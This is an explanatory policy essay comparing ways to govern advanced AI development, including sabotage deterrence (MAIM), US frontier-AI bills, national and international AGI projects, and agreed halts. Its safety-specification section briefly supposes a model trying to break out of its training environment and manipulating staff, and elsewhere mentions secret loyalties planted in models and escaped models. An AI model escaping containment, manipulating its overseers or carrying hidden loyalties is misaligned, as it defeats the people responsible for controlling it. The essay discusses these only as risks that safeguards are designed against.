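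A threat to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project can work only if the government making it knows how far the project has got, both sides understand roughly what would provoke an attack, the attack could disrupt the project, and the conflict would stay limited.

A rival's progress is hard to judge because even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its initial training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty its main objection to MAIM.

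False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in ten is a real bid for dominance. If spies raise the alarm over 90 per cent of those bids and 20 per cent of the other projects, two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They are right, but a government that has publicly threatened to act on an alarm is under more pressure to act on a false one. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could use a different threat to obtain inspections, but that would widen the dispute beyond AI.

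Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems build the next generation without people, as the main red line. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because superintelligence might follow before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years to follow.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The early steps were arguably visible by October 2026, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering. Nobody has announced a point at which these agents go from assisting that work to automating it.

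Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But AI research is normal business, not a hostile act like an attack on a power grid. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that more easily, though everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

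Sabotage also might not stop a determined government. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. In an earlier essay, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a government would lose about as much by halting a project as by losing it to an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

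A simple example shows how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a government. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the government, and trying costs 10 whether or not it succeeds. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10 per cent, so sabotage must work at least nine times in ten. If a failed attempt also brought wider attacks that did the government 40 worth of damage, the chance of success would have to be above about 36 per cent. The threat would then deter more governments, but carrying it out would be much closer to war.

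Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop every project. A government that had to protect its data centres would have less to spend on research, and if it ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. However, the protection could make the next crisis worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes.

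The hardest part would be keeping such a conflict limited. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. A government close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, because finishing first might protect it from attack.

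Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a rival's bid for total power, and expect other governments to come to agree. Attitudes to attacking data centres may already be changing. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. The security analyst Jacob Stokes has written that in some circumstances the US government should consider striking Chinese data centres, even before China develops AGI. But neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons, so Iran's attacks are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on China or the United States.

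Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking China as the state that might attack:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. But the second claim already includes that delay, so on these figures the chance of a six-month delay is at least 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The estimates are personal judgements, but they suggest that an attack followed by continued American racing deserves nearly as much attention as a settlement.

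### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

MAIM rests partly on the fear that superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, by destroying them before launch or by intercepting every missile. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

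Fearon argues that an attacker could never properly test such a complicated operation before relying on it. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

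A country with many warheads has an advantage over an attacker trying to stop them all. Suppose it has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, three warheads will get through on average, and the attacker has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping them all. The attacker would do much better if one flaw could disable the whole arsenal, which is a reason to keep several kinds of weapon and separate control systems.

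If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less reason to launch a preventive attack, since it could still deter the winner of the race. But its leaders have to believe that it could. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. Better protection for nuclear forces would therefore help most if governments could show one another that it worked without revealing how to defeat it.

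### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous because uncertainty about rivals' capabilities worsens the security dilemma. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, as long as governments and companies could observe one another's progress through published tests and computing power use.

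Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions, and to find consequences their own staff had missed. She imagines many independent systems with shared methods for testing their forecasts, rather than a single system run by the United Nations.

Faster development reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. A 2 per cent yearly risk adds up to 33 per cent over 20 years. Shortening the period to 10 years would lower the total to 18 per cent, but if the faster race also doubled the yearly risk, the total would be 34 per cent.

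Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the race does add to the danger. He notes that leading companies now typically allow days or weeks for outside testing of a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods explain part of the change, but he attributes some of it to competition.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On Brundage's timetable, the period of uncertainty that Kreps wants to shorten would already be short, and there would be very little time to arrange the openness her argument depends on. She accepts that a state might gain by hiding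 its progress while others revealed theirs. The main weakness in her case for speed is that a race gives states more reason to do this.

### Many sites, many developers and verification

Spreading computers across more sites makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr also favours dispersing and protecting the industry, and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so neither country should need to stop the other at the last moment.

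If a sudden leap is possible, dispersal has a serious drawback, because rivals would find it harder to see what a country was doing and inspectors would have more places to check. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that states might deliberately concentrate their computing power to remain vulnerable to each other. That would make cheating easier to detect, but also make a mistaken attack more likely to succeed.

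Having more developers could reduce the risk of attack in some ways and increase it in others. Companies that publish test results and sell their models reveal more about their progress than a secret national project would, and each may have too little computing power to alarm a foreign government. But inspectors must watch every company, and a government may be unable to promise that all of them will obey an agreement.

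In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also doubt that ordinary arms control would work for AI, because military and civilian systems are so alike. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different, for example by using distinct hardware. Such a group would be easier to organise with five large developers than with fifty.

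Several developers working in a limited number of declared data centres would probably alarm a rival government less than a secret national project would, and there would still be few enough sites for inspectors to check. The developers would be safer from preventive attack only while none of them was far ahead. If one company seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, a foreign government would have much the same reason to attack it as to attack a national project.

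## Arrangements between one national project and free competition

Most detailed proposals for developing advanced AI fall between a secretive state project and an unregulated race. The table compares seven arrangements by who may train the most capable models, who may use them, who can stop the work, what holds rivals back, and why other countries would take part.

| Arrangement | Who may train | Who may use the models | Who can stop the work | What holds rivals back | Why other countries would take part |
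|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Any company that follows the rules | Customers | A regulator or a court | Export controls | There is nothing to join |
| One project for basic training | The project | Customers of several competing companies | The government | A ban on other large training runs at home | Not settled |
| One national project with safeguards | The project | Whomever the government admits | A board, the president and, briefly, any engineer | The same ban | It is for one country |
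| International project with a monopoly | The project | Members, and others by agreement | Member governments | A ban that members enforce | Profits, chips and a say in decisions |
| International laboratory without a monopoly | The laboratory and everyone else | Anyone, if it publishes its work | The governments that pay for it | Nothing | Shared costs |
| Companies with shareholders worldwide | Those companies | Customers | Directors and the host government | Their own stake in the profits | Profits |
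| Agreed halt | Nobody, above a set scale | Everyone keeps existing models | Work has already stopped | Inspections and control of chips | Safety from a rival's project |

### Regulated companies

Several bills before Congress in the autumn of 2026 would keep the developers separate and regulate them. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

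Under the bill, any company could still train a frontier model, defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but bigger companies would have more duties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, it would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

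A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is looser than a cap on the risk. A model with $500 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, because the expected loss would be $100 billion.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The official could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

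On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of another bill, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The two bills define the danger in similar terms but differ over who would judge it and who could act on it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

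| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate developers | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department | Nobody |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, for a limited time | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| When the government must prove its case | At a hearing after the order, if the company asks for one | Before the order |

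Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition is weak because an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

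Licences would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their own verifiers. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors became much more truthful when researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The factories also polluted less. Congress could have the Commerce Department assign verifiers in the same way.

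The dispute over blocking a model is harder to settle. Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since in June 2026 the government forced it to withdraw two models without publishing any evidence. But its draft would require the court to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe would probably consider that harm anyway, but might take weeks to decide which experts to believe.

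The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a frontier model before a court rules. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding. Letting the Secretary act first seems better, provided that the hearings are quick, because a mistaken order might lose a company several weeks of sales, while waiting for a court would leave everyone else exposed if the danger was real. The Act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although an official could still cite another reason, such as export control.

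Both bills would override state laws on frontier safety, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Hashim is very critical of the draft but thinks its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

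A third bill would go further than either. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, published by Biometric Update, describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before anyone could sell them. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

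### One project for basic training

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar warned against a single western project, but Davidson has also sketched a version that might be less dangerous. One project would do all the pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. It would also test the models for catastrophic risks and train AI agents to help with its own research. The law would forbid it from doing anything else. More than five companies would then adapt its models, build products on them and sell access.

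The companies would compete for customers, but they could no longer race to scale up pre-training. The project would have no products to sell, so it could not charge monopoly prices. Davidson admits that more work is needed on whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power in this way.

Much of a model's ability now comes from later training, which the product companies would control. Further training made Moonshot's Kimi much better at hacking, for example. The companies could start a new race in later training unless the government limited that too.

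The companies would also be a weak check on the project, because all their products would come from the same models. If someone had built a secret loyalty into one of those models, every company would pass it on to its customers. The companies could look for secret loyalties more thoroughly if they had the weights, but thieves would then have at least five more places to steal the weights from. The project would also keep the research agents, which may be the most powerful systems of all, so Davidson's design limits what the project may sell more effectively than what it can do.

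### A specification for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have a national project. It sets out seven features that would make one safer, most of which depend on the goodwill of those in charge.

| Feature | What it requires | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Reports every quarter, after each set increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed ability; a protected way to dissent | Leaders who ignore the reports or punish dissenters |
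| Emergency pauses | Any engineer can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs approval from senior staff | Managers who restart the run |
| Board | Civilian experts with power from Congress to refuse each new step | A president who appoints compliant members |
| Audit | A special inspector general, and a separate team to estimate the risk of disaster | Dismissal of the inspector |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts of foreign progress who work apart from the builders | Leaders who want alarming estimates |
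| Verification | A laboratory outside the project that develops ways to check a treaty | Lack of money |
| Limits on automated research | A cap on how much AI may speed up the work | Fear of losing a race |

The emergency pause shows how detailed the specification is. An engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment would contact a senior colleague on duty, who would halt the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and the board would make the final decision.

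A supermajority of the board would also have to approve the main stages of a model's development, including the start of pre-training, the model's first use inside the project, and any extension of the systems or data it can reach. The engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was below an agreed limit. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so pauses are likely. A government that had set up the project to win a race might find such pauses hard to accept.

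Because the board must vote to allow each step, leaving its seats empty would in principle stop the project. Appointing members who always vote yes would be a more effective way to avoid the board's control. The specification uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for the board and federal inspectors general as a model for the auditors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required, and in June he dismissed a member of the commission. A court later found that dismissals of inspectors general had been unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

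So the specification protects better against careless leaders than against leaders who want to misuse the project. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from its scope, though it lists "internal coup" among the crises to plan for. It suggests an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but neither would help much if the person planning the coup commanded both the project and the army.

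### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

An international project could avoid making one government responsible for all the safeguards. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes MacAskill's version in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan could join as "Chinese Taipei" but would not be a founder, even though it makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

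The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approved and could check that the model would not learn to automate much AI research. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit and did not attack members would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

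Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would own 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Further members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but the companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds AGI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

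That requirement might restrain the United States less than it appears. If only the founders' shares carried votes at first, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent. MacAskill's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision, so the United States would need the support of at least five others. This second condition gives the allies most of their power, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits it.

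The allies would also have some physical control. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights. Each founding country's leader would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each of the nine leaders had a 2 per cent chance a year of using a switch by mistake, or for leverage in another dispute, there would be a 17 per cent chance a year of at least one such shutdown. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept these switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

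Under the proposal, the United States would share costs with other countries, gain foreign researchers and get first access to the best chips. The other countries would have reason to join because the United States might otherwise build AGI without them. If the United States refused, they could withhold the machines needed to make chips, or sell those machines to China. MacAskill accepts that such threats look unlikely now and would become credible only if governments believed AGI was close. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to argue that growing shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

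MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons, both of which would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### CERN and MAGIC

Other proposals take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote, however much it pays. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

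People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different plans. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison for a scheme to build large shared computing centres, with €20 billion of European funding, so that European companies and scientists could train their own models. This scheme would increase the number of developers rather than merge them. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a laboratory devoted to safety research, with access to other developers' models. They recognised that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that needed them, and that companies might not trust it with their models.

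The comparison with CERN probably suits a safety laboratory best, because CERN has never had a monopoly. Its American rival Fermilab found the top quark in 1995, and that competition did physics no harm. But an AI laboratory that leaves its rivals free to compete cannot stop them from building superintelligence too early, and can only help them to be more careful. CERN's rule that results must be published would also be dangerous for a laboratory that trained frontier models.

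In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Unlike CERN, it would have a monopoly, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of MAGIC's work among themselves. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that only analyse medical scans.

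MAGIC has a simpler monopoly rule than MacAskill's project but would be much harder to achieve politically. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium and how they would enforce it. Their consortium resembles the American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, which failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the first risk. MacAskill's project avoids that problem at the start because it needs only American allies, but it could then alarm China as much as a national project would.

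### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's 2025 proposal is meant to give other countries a stake without creating a new international body. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, and investors anywhere could buy shares. Governments could invest too, as Norway's does through a fund that owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Investors and courts already know how companies work, so this could begin much sooner than a treaty organisation.

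Foreign shareholders would have less reason to sabotage a company that was earning them money. But this incentive is weaker for a government that fears attack than for one that fears being left poor, because a 5 per cent stake gives China no control over how the US army uses a company's models.

Owning shares may not bring much influence over the company either. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of the shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Bostrom's model would therefore need strong voting rules to spread control as well as profits.

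Foreign owners would also depend on the host government to respect their property. The United States could raise taxes on AGI profits or seize the companies. Other countries could threaten to seize American property in return, but that threat would be a weaker deterrent if AGI had made the United States far stronger than all of them. The proposal is most useful as an addition to competition between regulated companies, since it spreads some of the gains and doesn't require anyone to trust a new monopoly.

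### Agreeing not to build it

All the arrangements so far assume that someone should build AGI. Governments could instead agree to halt development until they have good reason to think it can continue safely. Advocates of a halt often want countries to first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and decide later whether to use it.

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's proposal and below outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. People could keep using existing models. Because better methods would make small training runs more powerful, the agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether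 a mathematician was working on a forbidden training method than to count chips.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a forbidden training run leaves no such physical trace in a data centre. Special chips could help, for example by running only with a valid licence or by blocking connections between large groups of chips. Rivals have developed verification technology together before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's underground nuclear tests to try out ways of verifying a limit on the size of such tests.

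A halt also needs a rule for ending it. If every member had to agree that development was safe, one cautious government could prolong the halt indefinitely. If each could decide for itself, the halt would end as soon as any government chose to resume development. Requiring a large majority vote would be a reasonable compromise, but a powerful country that lost the vote might leave the agreement.

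AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes a slowdown that keeps many developers in business. In this scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research would prevent anyone from holding a secret technical lead, but it would also make the best methods available to anyone who might cheat, so the plan would depend heavily on tracking chips.

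### Keeping the options open

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026, starts from the view that nobody yet knows which of these paths is right. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), it advises spending money now on measures that would keep several options available. These include tools for verifying agreements, better knowledge of AI development at home and abroad, officials who know how to regulate the technology, and emergency plans.

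The strategy distinguishes seven broad policies. They include American dominance, joint development with China, a verified moratorium, and acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe. In the most extreme case, if nothing else could work, the United States would build self-sufficient settlements to keep some people alive and free. The choice depends on five uncertainties:

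| If it turns out that | The case grows for |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous AI is close | Buying time and building defences |
| People and advanced AI can live together stably | Building and deploying it |
| Rivals can agree on restraint | A moratorium or joint development |
| One country can gain and keep a decisive advantage | Dominance |
| Technology controls can suppress a rival's programme | Forcing rivals to stop |

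The obvious objection is that companies and rival states will keep acting while the government waits to learn more, and may leave it without a choice. For example, once developers have published a dangerous model's weights, a monopoly on that model is no longer possible. Waiting also means continuing with whatever policy is already in place. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies developing advanced AI, thinks American policy mostly accelerates development, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

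Suppose a government thinks restraint and rapid development are equally likely to be right, and expects to know which in two years. Suppose also that if it continues with rapid development, there is a 60 per cent chance that restraint will no longer be possible by then. It would end up with the right policy 70 per cent of the time. If it chooses restraint now and has a 20 per cent chance of falling too far behind to switch, that rises to 90 per cent. Swapping the 60 and the 20 would make rapid development the better choice. The decision therefore depends on which option would be harder to recover later, and a government can't avoid that judgement by waiting.

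RAND's strategy partly answers the objection because it requires immediate spending. It would fail if a government supported keeping its options open but did not fund them. Work on verification may need to start earliest. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that a good prototype of a chip able to enforce agreed rules would take about 18 months of concerted work, and also cites RAND's view that developing and deploying such chips could take several years. A government that waited for proof of danger before starting might be unable to check an agreement in time.
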